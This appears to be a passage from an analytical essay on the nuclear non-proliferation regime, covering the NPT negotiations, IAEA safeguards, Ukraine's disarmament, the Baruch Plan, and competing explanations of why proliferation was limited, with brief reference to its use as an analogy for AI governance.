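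The two superpowers each proposed a draft treaty in 1965 but disagreed about nuclear sharing within NATO. The United States eventually gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and the negotiators settled the wording of Article I, which bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or control of them. The article does not mention weapons that stay under American control on allied soil, so the United States could keep its weapons in Europe. In August 1967 the two delegations presented identical drafts in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July.

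The superpowers wrote most of the treaty's text, but other governments won concessions in return, including the promise of peaceful nuclear technology. The political scientist Dane Swango argues that this promise was hollow, according to Vaynman's review of his work in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015). The United States was already supplying this technology, and the treaty did not stop it from supplying countries that stayed out. The offer also appealed mainly to countries with no nuclear technology, while Washington was more worried about those that had it.

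The negotiations support Coe and Vaynman's main claim, since the treaty became possible only once Washington gave up its plan for a shared nuclear fleet, which Moscow would not tolerate. Their explanation of why Washington changed its mind, which stresses the trouble France caused as a nuclear-armed ally, is less secure. Miller replies that Kennedy at one point offered France missiles for its nuclear force if it would join the fleet, which a president worried about allied nuclear weapons would be unlikely to do. He adds that Coe and Vaynman's own article traces the decision to drop the fleet to deliberations after China's test. Coe answers that by 1961 Kennedy was already adding locks to American weapons in Europe and demanding a veto over the fleet. France may have started the change in American thinking, but China's test came much closer to the decision to drop the fleet.

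### How the superpowers treated hold-outs and cheats

Coe and Vaynman also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its rules. They found that the reactions supported their theory, which predicts that both superpowers would press hold-outs to join, respond to suspicious nuclear activity, and refuse to help or reassure any state that wanted a bomb. Coe reports that from the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation in every case, even when it only suspected that a state was interested in a bomb or able to build one.

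They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. If the theory is right, simply comparing the treaty's members with non-members would miss part of the effect, because the superpowers also pressured states outside the treaty. But the size of the reduction is inferred from the theory, since the data cover how the superpowers behaved and don't measure how many bombs they prevented.

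South Africa illustrates both the cooperation and its limits. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from both superpowers and several Western European governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the case important but the circumstances unusual. South Africa still went on to build nuclear weapons in secret.

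### One treaty and many private deals

Governments did not all need the same persuading. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the regime as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. In his model each state has a local rival. Having the bomb when the rival does not is worth *z* to a state, and building it costs *c*. The nuclear powers offer a benefit *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state joins if

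*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*,

meaning that the benefit and the penalty together at least match what it would gain from the bomb. A further penalty deters states from joining and then cheating.

A single treaty is easier to negotiate than many private deals, but it must offer every state enough to satisfy the most reluctant one, so the others get more than they need. Private deals avoid this waste, but the nuclear powers must negotiate each one separately. Verdier shows that the best policy is a mixture. States that give up little join on the treaty's terms alone, more reluctant states also get a private deal, and the most reluctant stay outside and face sanctions.

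Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly and would probably have settled for less than the treaty offered. Sweden was harder to satisfy, because its prime minister had told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. The treaty addressed that worry. Norway had American protection through NATO and ruled out a bomb early, and most of Eastern Europe similarly relied on Soviet protection. Verdier adds that nuclear programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran accelerated as Soviet guarantees lost credibility and then lapsed in 1991. North Korea is the most convincing example, because it was the only one of the three with a Soviet defence treaty.

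Verdier finds the expected statistical relationship between the burden of complying, the private incentives a state received and its decision to join. This is evidence about why states joined, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have built a bomb. Swango's research also weakens one part of the model, because access to nuclear technology was a weak incentive if states could get it without joining. More importantly, Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers act as a single player, and Coe and Vaynman's theory is needed to explain why they would.

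### The suppliers' cartel

India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed a gap in the treaty. India had never joined, and it had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began to coordinate their nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has more than 40 members. Members agree to export listed nuclear goods only under safeguards and with a promise of peaceful use. They also agree to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways of making material for a bomb. These guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

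William Burr's history of the group, which Gavin and colleagues also review, shows that the Soviet Union supported the idea early while France held out. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, complained that the Western European allies had been the "most troublesome". Washington found it easier to recruit the Soviet Union than its own allies, which is hard to explain by American leadership alone. But Britain and Canada wanted stricter controls than the United States did, so the superpowers were not the only countries pushing for controls.

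Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) explains why such a cartel should slow proliferation. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other to get better technology with fewer conditions. The great powers try to restrain the suppliers, and Gheorghe expects them to succeed most often when there is one great power and least often when there are three or more. With two, success depends on how intense their rivalry is.

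Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, or roughly 2.3, 1.3 and 0.4 per decade. South Africa also gave up its weapons in the last period. The pattern fits her theory and Miller's explanation based on American sanctions laws about equally well, and the numbers are very small. Her second period also includes the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were terrible. Sarkar doubts that the controls worked well even then, because so much nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses.

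### Parity and the German question

Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but thinks Coe and Vaynman are wrong about why. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, he extends his argument about Soviet nuclear strength, saying that both superpowers were now vulnerable and needed a stable Europe. Because a divided Germany was at the centre of the Cold War, stability required keeping West Germany non-nuclear. On this view, non-proliferation was partly a by-product of a wider settlement. Cameron similarly describes arms control as a way for both superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance that might otherwise have led to war between them.

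Nuti's best evidence comes from research by Balazs Szalontai on Soviet policy towards India. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. In 1967 and 1968 India's criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow, which feared that West Germany would repeat the criticism. By the time India tested in 1974, West Germany had signed, and Moscow did not criticise the test. A nuclear India might also be useful against China.

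Moscow's silence does not contradict Coe and Vaynman's claim that the superpowers refused to help states that wanted the bomb, though it falls far short of joint enforcement. But if West Germany had been Moscow's only concern, it would have had little reason to support the suppliers' group in 1975 or raise the alarm about South Africa in 1977. Nuti seems right about what brought the Soviet Union into the treaty, while Coe and Vaynman better explain why it kept cooperating afterwards.

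### One superpower, then three

*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) shows that the regime grew stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is evidence against the claim that it needed two enforcers. During the Cold War, states that resisted the treaty could exploit the rivalry, either by making themselves useful to one superpower or by threatening to defect to the other. After 1991 they had no rival superpower to turn to. The United States won an indefinite extension of the treaty in 1995, which the two superpowers together had failed to get in the 1960s, and stricter inspections followed.

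This is strong evidence against the idea that two enforcers are better than one. It is easier to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which they designed for a world with two superpowers. Moscow's cooperation mattered because Moscow could wreck the regime. Once Moscow lost that ability, Washington could enforce the rules with less help, though it carried a greater burden itself.

Russia and China can again obstruct enforcement. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a Quincy Institute brief, Petrovics (2026) describes how both went from supporting sanctions on Iran and North Korea to blocking them. Russia has relied on arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine, and China buys a great deal of Iranian oil. Petrovics still thinks the United States, Russia and China would all gain from cooperating, because an arms race among them could push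 American allies near Russia and China to build their own bombs.

Coe and Vaynman did not say whether China would collude, a question that Macdonald raises in her review. By their logic, China has a reason to, because it would have much to fear from a Japanese or South Korean bomb and Washington is best placed to prevent one. But China's only formal ally, North Korea, already has nuclear weapons, so China has less to lose from proliferation among its own friends than the Soviet Union did. If a third enforcer joined in the invented example above, each power's share of the burden of stopping eight states would fall from 40 units to about 27, but each would have to trust two rivals instead of one.

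The other theories are mostly gloomier. Gheorghe predicts more proliferation, because several competing great powers will struggle to control suppliers. In Verdier's model, a split among the nuclear powers would make it harder to offer reluctant states a deal or to punish them for refusing it. Nuti's account is more hopeful in one respect, because as China's arsenal grows, Washington and Beijing may come to feel as vulnerable to each other as Washington and Moscow did in the 1960s, and look for a settlement. But Petrovics finds that China has so far refused arms control talks, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, according to Ethik und Militär's *Non-proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons*.

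Selective proliferation is also back in the American debate, now called "friendly proliferation". Chevreuil (2026) reports that several people who joined the second Trump administration had written about the idea at think tanks, including Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. In office, Colby has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe. The military case for letting one or a few allies have the bomb, as given in the preface to a paper by Hoell (2026), is that an enemy might be able to deter one nuclear-armed opponent but not several. The preface calls it highly debatable whether those allies could get the bomb without setting off a cascade of further proliferation.

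If Washington allowed a South Korean bomb, for example, Miller's theory predicts that neighbours such as Japan would want one too. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that Russia or China would also start helping their own friends get nuclear weapons, which would make proliferation much harder for the United States to contain.

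## The case for a legitimate international institution

In 1962 the secretary-general of the United Nations asked governments on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did the same. A superpower could press some of those neighbours, but it could not easily convince a government that distrusted it that they were complying. People who credit the treaty and its inspectors argue that a common promise, checked by a body most governments trust, let many countries safely forgo nuclear weapons without anyone coercing them.

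Such a system depends on consent. In *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, Steven Miller (not the Nicholas Miller who studies sanctions) points out that states must both accept legal limits and let someone audit their compliance. The IAEA cannot force its way into a plant, so it matters whether governments think inspection is rightful, or at least fair enough to tolerate.

### What inspectors tell the neighbours

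Joseph Nye, a political scientist who helped run non-proliferation policy under President Carter, thinks many states had practical reasons to join. In a 1987 interview, he says they wanted a system that kept their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons and had inspectors to verify it (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*). In *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* (1981), Nye warns readers that he was responsible for much of the policy he assesses. He argues that safeguards need not be perfect to deter a government from diverting nuclear material, since it only has to fear that inspectors might notice.

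Kaplow (2014) theorizes in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that each government will tolerate a certain amount of cheating by others before it cheats too. Suppose, for illustration, that one of ten states will cheat whatever happens, a second will cheat if it sees one other state cheating, a third if it sees two, and so on. Once the first state is known to be cheating, the others follow one by one until all ten cheat. But if the second state would cheat only after seeing two others do so, nobody follows the first, and the other nine states comply.

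Inspection makes cheating riskier. It also makes a clean record believable, because a lack of known violations means little if nobody could have detected one. But inspectors who expose a cheat may prompt other governments to exceed the limits on their own nuclear programs. The US government has at times kept quiet about other states' nuclear work for this reason.

Kaplow tested the theory on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states. He measured the regime's record by the change over three years in the number of members pursuing a bomb. Each additional violator was associated with roughly double the odds that a given member had a weapons programme, and this held when he controlled for wealth, recent wars, alliances and nuclear-armed rivals. He found no such link when few members accepted inspections, but it could be large once a quarter or more did. Members with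 a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to pursue weapons, which fits poorly with the explanation from American guarantees, though perhaps countries in danger seek both allies and weapons.

There are three reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. They rely on what researchers now know about when programmes began, but governments could react only to violations they knew about at the time, and few knew before 1991 how far Iraq had got. Kaplow also defines the trend so that a state that starts a programme adds to the count it is supposed to be reacting to. Finally, inspections spread fastest in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had gone and American power was at its height, so it is hard to separate the effect of inspections from that of American power.

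Japan, the main case in *Compliance*, shows more clearly how officials reasoned. After China's 1964 test, secret commissions studied whether Japan should build a bomb, and officials warned the Americans that more tests by India or others might change Japan's mind. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. Its defence planners reconsidered the question in 1994 and 1995 and decided against nuclear weapons, listing damage to the non-proliferation regime among the drawbacks. This is what we would expect if Japan's restraint depended on that of other countries. However, a Japanese memo from 1974 argued that being able to build a bomb quickly would frighten Washington into offering a stronger security guarantee, which fits the explanation based on American power just as well.

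A great power can also supply information. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium, and in 1977 Nye showed a French official American intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb. He recalls the official saying, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." Nye credits the evidence, rather than American pressure, with changing the French position. But France was an ally with its own means of checking, and a non-aligned government would have had less reason to believe American intelligence. An international inspectorate's advantage is greatest with such governments, provided they think it is independent. CSIS believes the inspectors' reputation for independence grew in 2003, when they contradicted the American case for war in Iraq.

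### What membership adds to the price of cheating

Defenders of the NPT argue that a clear promise makes it easier for others to punish a violation, even though the treaty has no penalties of its own and sceptics therefore call it a scrap of paper. The United States had no such clear promise from India before India's 1974 test. Nye recalls that the United States had told India it would regard using American-supplied material in an explosion as a breach of their supply agreement. India disagreed, and the wording was loose enough to support either reading. The two governments "talked past each other", and Washington had less leverage as a result.

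An NPT member that refuses inspectors has to explain why, and it cannot easily claim to have been singled out, because nearly every state has accepted the same duty. Membership also gives a government that has cheated a way to restore its standing by showing that it has stopped. IAEA inspectors oversaw the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear facilities in the 1990s, checked Libya's compliance after it gave up its programme in 2003, and monitored the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Other governments would have found it harder to promise sanctions relief without a trusted body to confirm that a country had stopped.

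The treaty may also strengthen domestic opponents of nuclear weapons. CSIS, drawing on work by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, gives the example of companies that run nuclear power plants, which have reason to press their government to comply because they need foreign fuel and equipment. This effect is plausible but probably weaker than in trade, where many firms gain directly from an agreement and will lobby for it. Few companies care much whether their country is in the NPT. And when a power company presses for compliance because it fears losing American uranium, as Japanese companies had reason to fear, the pressure comes partly from the United States.

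### A norm against the bomb

Many leaders in the 1950s and 1960s thought of the bomb as a mark of a great power. Under the NPT, any member other than the five recognized nuclear powers would break a promise by acquiring one. India, which had never joined, still called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which suggests that even countries outside the treaty saw some drawback to openly becoming a nuclear-armed state.

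In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee (2009) uses social psychology to distinguish three ways a norm against nuclear weapons can work. In persuasion, leaders come to believe that their country is better off without the weapons. In social conformity, they still want the weapons but give them up to win approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, they copy a country they admire or want to resemble. Rublee looks for all three in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany.

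Only persuasion clearly amounts to legitimacy. Social conformity is a response to rewards, though the rewards are standing and acceptance instead of money or protection. Restraint based on conformity may therefore end if friendly governments stop valuing it, whereas a persuaded government should hold back even when nobody is watching.

All three produce the same visible behaviour, and so does American pressure. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* attributes Japan's and Egypt's joining the NPT to what Washington did, and these are two of Rublee's five cases. The Japanese documents also show little persuasion. Officials weighed threats, guarantees and the risk that the regime would collapse, which is closer to Kaplow's theory than to a moral conversion.

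Nye describes a more modest kind of persuasion. Carter's first moves against plutonium fuel angered many governments, so the United States launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Nye wanted the study to get foreign ministries and leaders' offices to take up a question they had left to atomic energy ministries, which were close to the industry. He thinks it succeeded, though he had not expected it to win everyone over to the American view. The shared forum changed which officials dealt with the issue, although the Americans had thought of it and knew what they wanted from it.

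Some people still see the bomb as a source of status. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, cites Shintaro Ishihara, a nationalist Japanese politician who complained that the diplomatic voice of countries without nuclear weapons was "overwhelmingly weak". Uppsala University (2026) asks whether agreement around the norm is weakening, and suggests that the norm may last longer if people connect it with other norms they care about, such as the protection of civilians.

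### How the IAEA gained its authority

At first, the IAEA had little authority. Its founding statute allowed inspections, but mostly of material that came through the agency or that governments chose to submit. Its first safeguards, in 1959, covered three tons of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Supplier countries preferred to deal directly with buyers. India objected to inspection as a new kind of colonial control, and the Soviet Union sided with India until the early 1960s.

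Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, which draws on archives and interviews, describes it as mainly a scientific and technical organisation in its first decade. It trained scientists, sent out experts and helped members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Roehrlich argues that promoting nuclear technology while policing it was central to the agency's legitimacy, even though the two tasks seem contradictory. Governments that would have avoided an agency that only carried out inspections had something to gain from joining this one. By 1970, when the NPT gave the agency a much larger inspection job, its members were used to working with it.

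Tannenwald, however, doubts that an agency still committed to "atoms for peace" can fully support non-proliferation. Kaplow's data give this doubt some support, since members that took part in more IAEA projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. States that already wanted a bomb may have sought out the projects, but in that case the agency was helping would-be proliferators. The technical help that made inspection acceptable probably carried some proliferation risk.

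The agency's design gives inspectors some protection from governments. Its statute forbids the director general and staff to take instructions from outside. It also has a board of member governments decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, so inspectors can report what they measured and leave the governments to debate the consequences. The protection is only partial, because the same board chooses the director general and a state can refuse individual inspectors.

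Before the NPT, safeguards usually covered particular plants, often because a supplier had insisted on them. Negotiators settled the details of the treaty's wider system in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets, so the negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed points. The treaty gives members 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but Kaplow finds that only 55 per cent had one in 1995, rising to 87 per cent by 2010.

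A large loophole remained for states that said they had very little nuclear material. They could sign a small quantities protocol, which excused them from most reporting and inspection, and the agency could not check whether they qualified. No state is known to have used such a protocol to hide a weapons programme, though Saudi Arabia aroused suspicion by signing one. In 2005 the agency introduced a stricter version, which binds only the states that accept it.

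Iraq exposed a more serious weakness. Before 1991, it did some of its secret nuclear work right next to buildings that inspectors visited. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to make such work much harder to hide. A state that accepts it must declare a wider range of nuclear activities, including sites with no nuclear material, and must let inspectors visit at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and collect dust, since tiny particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work.

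The protocol soon led South Korea, a close American ally, to make an embarrassing admission. After accepting the protocol in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. The quantities were far too small for a bomb. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the Security Council. It later sent Iran's case there, and critics saw a double standard.

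The states that most need monitoring can still refuse the Additional Protocol. Egypt has refused it, and Gibbons noted in 2021 that Russia and China had still agreed to help with its planned reactor at El Dabaa. Even an inspectorate that has gained considerable authority through competence may still need powerful suppliers to make its toughest rules a condition of trade.

### Ukraine's nuclear inheritance

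When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. In July 1990, before independence, Ukraine's parliament had declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. In May 1992 the government promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state as soon as possible.

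Many Ukrainian politicians then had second thoughts. Russia was disputing control of Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and members of parliament asked why Ukraine should give it such valuable weapons. In 1993 parliament claimed ownership of the weapons. That November it ratified START, the treaty reducing American and Soviet long-range weapons, but said Ukraine was not bound by the promise to join the NPT.

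American and Russian pressure mattered, and so did money. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American help with dismantling, and security assurances. Ukraine joined the NPT that December, and the last warheads left in June 1996.

The historian Mariana Budjeryn, who has studied the Ukrainian archives, argues that this overlooks the treaty's role. Ukraine tried to claim a position between the NPT's two classes of member, as the rightful owner of weapons that it did not fully control and would give up in return for fair compensation. The treaty had no such category. To keep the weapons, Ukraine would have had to stay outside a nearly universal agreement just when, as a new country, it was seeking recognition, loans and friends in the West.

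The treaty also helped Washington and Moscow make the same demand without appearing to invent a rule for Ukraine. They could ask it to join on the terms that Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet weapons, accepted. Ukrainian negotiators used the norm too, arguing that their country deserved compensation and protection because it was disarming voluntarily.

Ukraine's 1990 declaration came before any American campaign, which counts against the view that Ukraine acted only under pressure. But the NPT was only one influence on it. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and giving up the weapons was a way to escape Moscow's military command. Ukraine would also have had to spend heavily to take over and maintain the arsenal. Most likely, the treaty did much to determine which outcomes were acceptable, while pressure and money determined the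 timing and terms. Without the NPT, Ukraine might have been able to bargain for some half-nuclear status that both Washington and Moscow would have hated.

The assurances did not protect Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Nye (2024), in *The non-proliferation problem*, thinks that keeping the weapons probably would not have prevented the invasion, but he worries about what happens if the belief that it would have spreads. Governments deciding whether to trust the regime will look at what happened to Ukraine, even though it could not readily have used the weapons.

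### Two classes of member

New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* suggests the NPT may be unique in history, because it combines a general rule against a weapon with acceptance that five states have it. Tannenwald thinks states can accept unequal duties like these if there is a principled reason for them, and that the promise of disarmament was supposed to be that reason. Once members decide that the five will keep their weapons indefinitely, the inequality looks like self-interest.

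Tannenwald adds other complaints from the non-nuclear states. Some countries have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, and the rest must rely on law and goodwill. The Security Council enforces non-proliferation, but nobody enforces disarmament or makes the five recognized nuclear states accept inspections. The United States has also pressed some countries to give up enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, although the treaty does not forbid it and at least 18 countries were already doing it when she wrote. South Korea, for example, resented being refused what Japan was allowed.

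Conservative critics of arms control answer that none of this affects who builds a bomb. They argue that India, Iran and North Korea acted for security reasons and would have done the same if the nuclear powers had kept every promise. Some dismiss complaints about fairness as a cynical excuse for seeking nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that many of the governments that complain are not seeking them.

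Both sides can be right, because unfairness seems to affect how much states cooperate with the regime more than whether they build a bomb. The Carter administration offered to help India's civilian nuclear programme, at one point with a plant to make heavy water, if India put all its facilities under inspection. Nye recalls that the offer failed partly because Indian officials associated full inspection with a treaty they considered discriminatory. At one review conference, non-aligned states refused to support tougher inspections that would have fallen mainly on countries like them. In 1995, Arab governments agreed to let the NPT be extended without a vote only alongside a resolution, aimed at Israel, that called on every state in the Middle East to join. Gibbons's finding that disarmament promises brought in few members is consistent with this, since a government can join an unfair treaty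 because it fears its neighbours and still refuse to do more than the minimum.

In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), Nye argued that other states could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers kept them for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, respected other states' independence and worked to rely on them less. He reasoned that spreading the bomb more evenly or abolishing it would make nuclear war more likely. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that if every country agreed to disarm, the successful cheats would most likely be secretive authoritarian states. These are serious arguments against rapid abolition, but they do much less to justify the current growth and modernisation of arsenals, which violates Nye's condition that the nuclear powers work to rely on these weapons less.

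Frustration with the nuclear powers produced a rival treaty. *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots* (Egel 2025) reviews Kjølv Egeland's account of the five decades of disarmament diplomacy that led to it. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop or possess nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory. Every nuclear-armed state and nearly all of the allies they protect stayed away from the negotiations.

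Opponents say the ban treaty weakens the NPT by drawing attention away from inspections and by letting members keep their existing safeguards without requiring the Additional Protocol. Supporters point out that the ban treaty endorses the NPT and that its duties are compatible with the NPT's. So far the supporters have the stronger argument, because no state has left the NPT to join the ban. The governments that joined rejected the privileges of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states by adopting a stricter rule against the bomb for everyone. Their choice is good evidence that many states believe in the norm against nuclear weapons, but it does little to show that they accept the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

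Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka make the more radical charge that a well-funded "nonproliferation complex" of government agencies, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes has turned a project of disarmament into a defence of the great powers' position. They argue that the complex gives those powers a permanent excuse for war, as in Iraq in 2003, breeds cynicism by tolerating broken promises, and crowds out bolder ideas such as a world government that would control all nuclear weapons.

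The 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example for those who credit a legitimate institution. Non-nuclear states could have made the treaty's survival conditional on disarmament, but they extended it indefinitely and gave up that leverage. The United States lobbied hard for this decision. Linda Gallini, an American official who worked on the campaign, recalled thousands of formal approaches to governments. The State Department office for the Pacific islands put together a package for island leaders that included a return flight to New York, a hotel booking and instructions on how to vote.

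But countries without nuclear weapons had their own good reasons to extend the treaty, because they could otherwise lose a system that kept their neighbours from getting the weapons. Canada, one of these countries, led the public campaign for extension. The regime's inspectors also did not support the case for invading Iraq. Craig and Ruzicka accept that the complex has played a part in some countries' decisions not to build a bomb. They also reject the main alternative, which is to let the weapons spread and trust deterrence. Another alternative, a world government, is not close.

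Their criticism is more damaging as a prediction. They think states tolerate the hypocrisy as long as they feel safe under American dominance, and will stop listening to appeals to the norm when they no longer feel safe. If they are right, some apparent belief in the regime is really contentment with the American-led order. South Korea has not built a bomb, but its renewed interest in one makes this hard to dismiss.

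### Money and intelligence

The IAEA also depends on powerful states for its daily work. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget and gives more in voluntary contributions. In 1982, after Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA inspection, the agency's annual conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its participation until the following year, which showed every later director general that the agency could lose its largest donor's support by offending it.

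Inspectors also rely on governments for intelligence, because they have no spies and a hidden plant is hard to find without a tip about where to look. They made little use of this intelligence before the discoveries in Iraq and have relied on it much more since. The governments with the most intelligence choose what to share and when, so they can influence which countries come under suspicion.

North Korea was an early test for the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1992 its inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste from that work. The board demanded access, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Its complaint that the agency served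 Washington had some basis, since American photographs had shown the inspectors where to look. But the inspectors had found the plutonium discrepancy themselves, so a board member who distrusted the photographs could still rely on their measurements.

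## The argument that leadership and legitimacy were both needed

The United States needed inspectors whom other governments would believe, and the inspectors needed American money and photographs. In *Going Nuclear?* (2023), David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin attribute the regime's success to this kind of mutual dependence. They are answering critics who credit American strategy with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and doubt that AI needs an agency like the IAEA. They accept that the regime depended on American leadership, but argue that neither this leadership nor the IAEA and the NPT "could have existed without each other".

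Backovsky and Bryson begin their history with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the IAEA four years later. The agency then had what they call a "grace period" to build expertise and win governments' trust. China's 1964 nuclear test prompted the United States and others to negotiate the NPT, and when the treaty came into force in 1970, the IAEA was ready to carry out inspections. They attribute the agency's success to a secretariat independent enough to be an honest broker, and to the combination of political and technical work in one body.

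The article is mostly about AI organisations and gives this argument only a few paragraphs. It mostly asserts rather than shows that leadership and the institution depended on each other, and the claim needs to be stated more exactly before anyone can test it.

### What would refute the claim

Taken literally, the claim is false. The United States was trying to stop the spread of the bomb in 1946, when there was no IAEA or NPT, and the IAEA existed for 13 years before the treaty came into force. Backovsky and Bryson presumably mean that neither leadership nor a legitimate institution could have made the regime succeed without the other. If *S* is the regime's success, *L* is leadership and *I* is a legitimate institution, the claim is

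*S* → (*L* and *I*).

On this argument, leadership and legitimacy were each necessary, so neither was sufficient alone. Backovsky and Bryson say only that the combination "permitted" the regime to work, not that it guaranteed success.

Failures are therefore weak evidence that leadership and legitimacy were both needed. A car that won't start with an empty tank fits the claim that cars need petrol, but its battery may be flat too. A car that runs on an empty tank would refute the claim. Likewise, a success that lacked either leadership or legitimacy would refute Backovsky and Bryson's argument.

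The best candidates for counterexamples are cases where American pressure seems to have worked alone. Taiwan gave in to American threats, but only after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1976, so it is not a clear example. South Africa called off its 1977 test without belonging to the treaty, but still built weapons. South Korea is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it backed down under American threats and it is difficult to see what belief in the treaty's legitimacy added.

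Backovsky and Bryson could reply that their claim is about the regime as a whole, not every country in it. That seems fair, but there has only ever been one non-proliferation regime, so nobody can compare it with others that lacked either leadership or legitimacy. The closest thing to a case of legitimacy without leadership is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Any other evidence has to come from different moments in the regime's own history.

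### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and produced almost half of the world's economic output. That January the United Nations created a commission of 12 countries to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted a plan for international control, with help from scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. President Truman chose the elder statesman Bernard Baruch to present the American position. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests, and Baruch added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions to the plan.

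Baruch (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Only it would be allowed to research atomic explosives.

This would have made inspection much easier. The IAEA has to judge whether a government is using its own plant for peaceful purposes. Under Baruch's plan no government could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding one that did would be enough to raise the alarm. The main danger was that a government might seize one of the authority's plants, and Baruch thought it could then have a bomb within 12 months. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones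 only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to the US Energy Department's history in OSTI's *International control*, he wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. At the end of the year the commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so the plan failed.

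At first glance, the plan seems to have failed because American leadership lacked legitimacy. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called it a device for preserving the American monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who also conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

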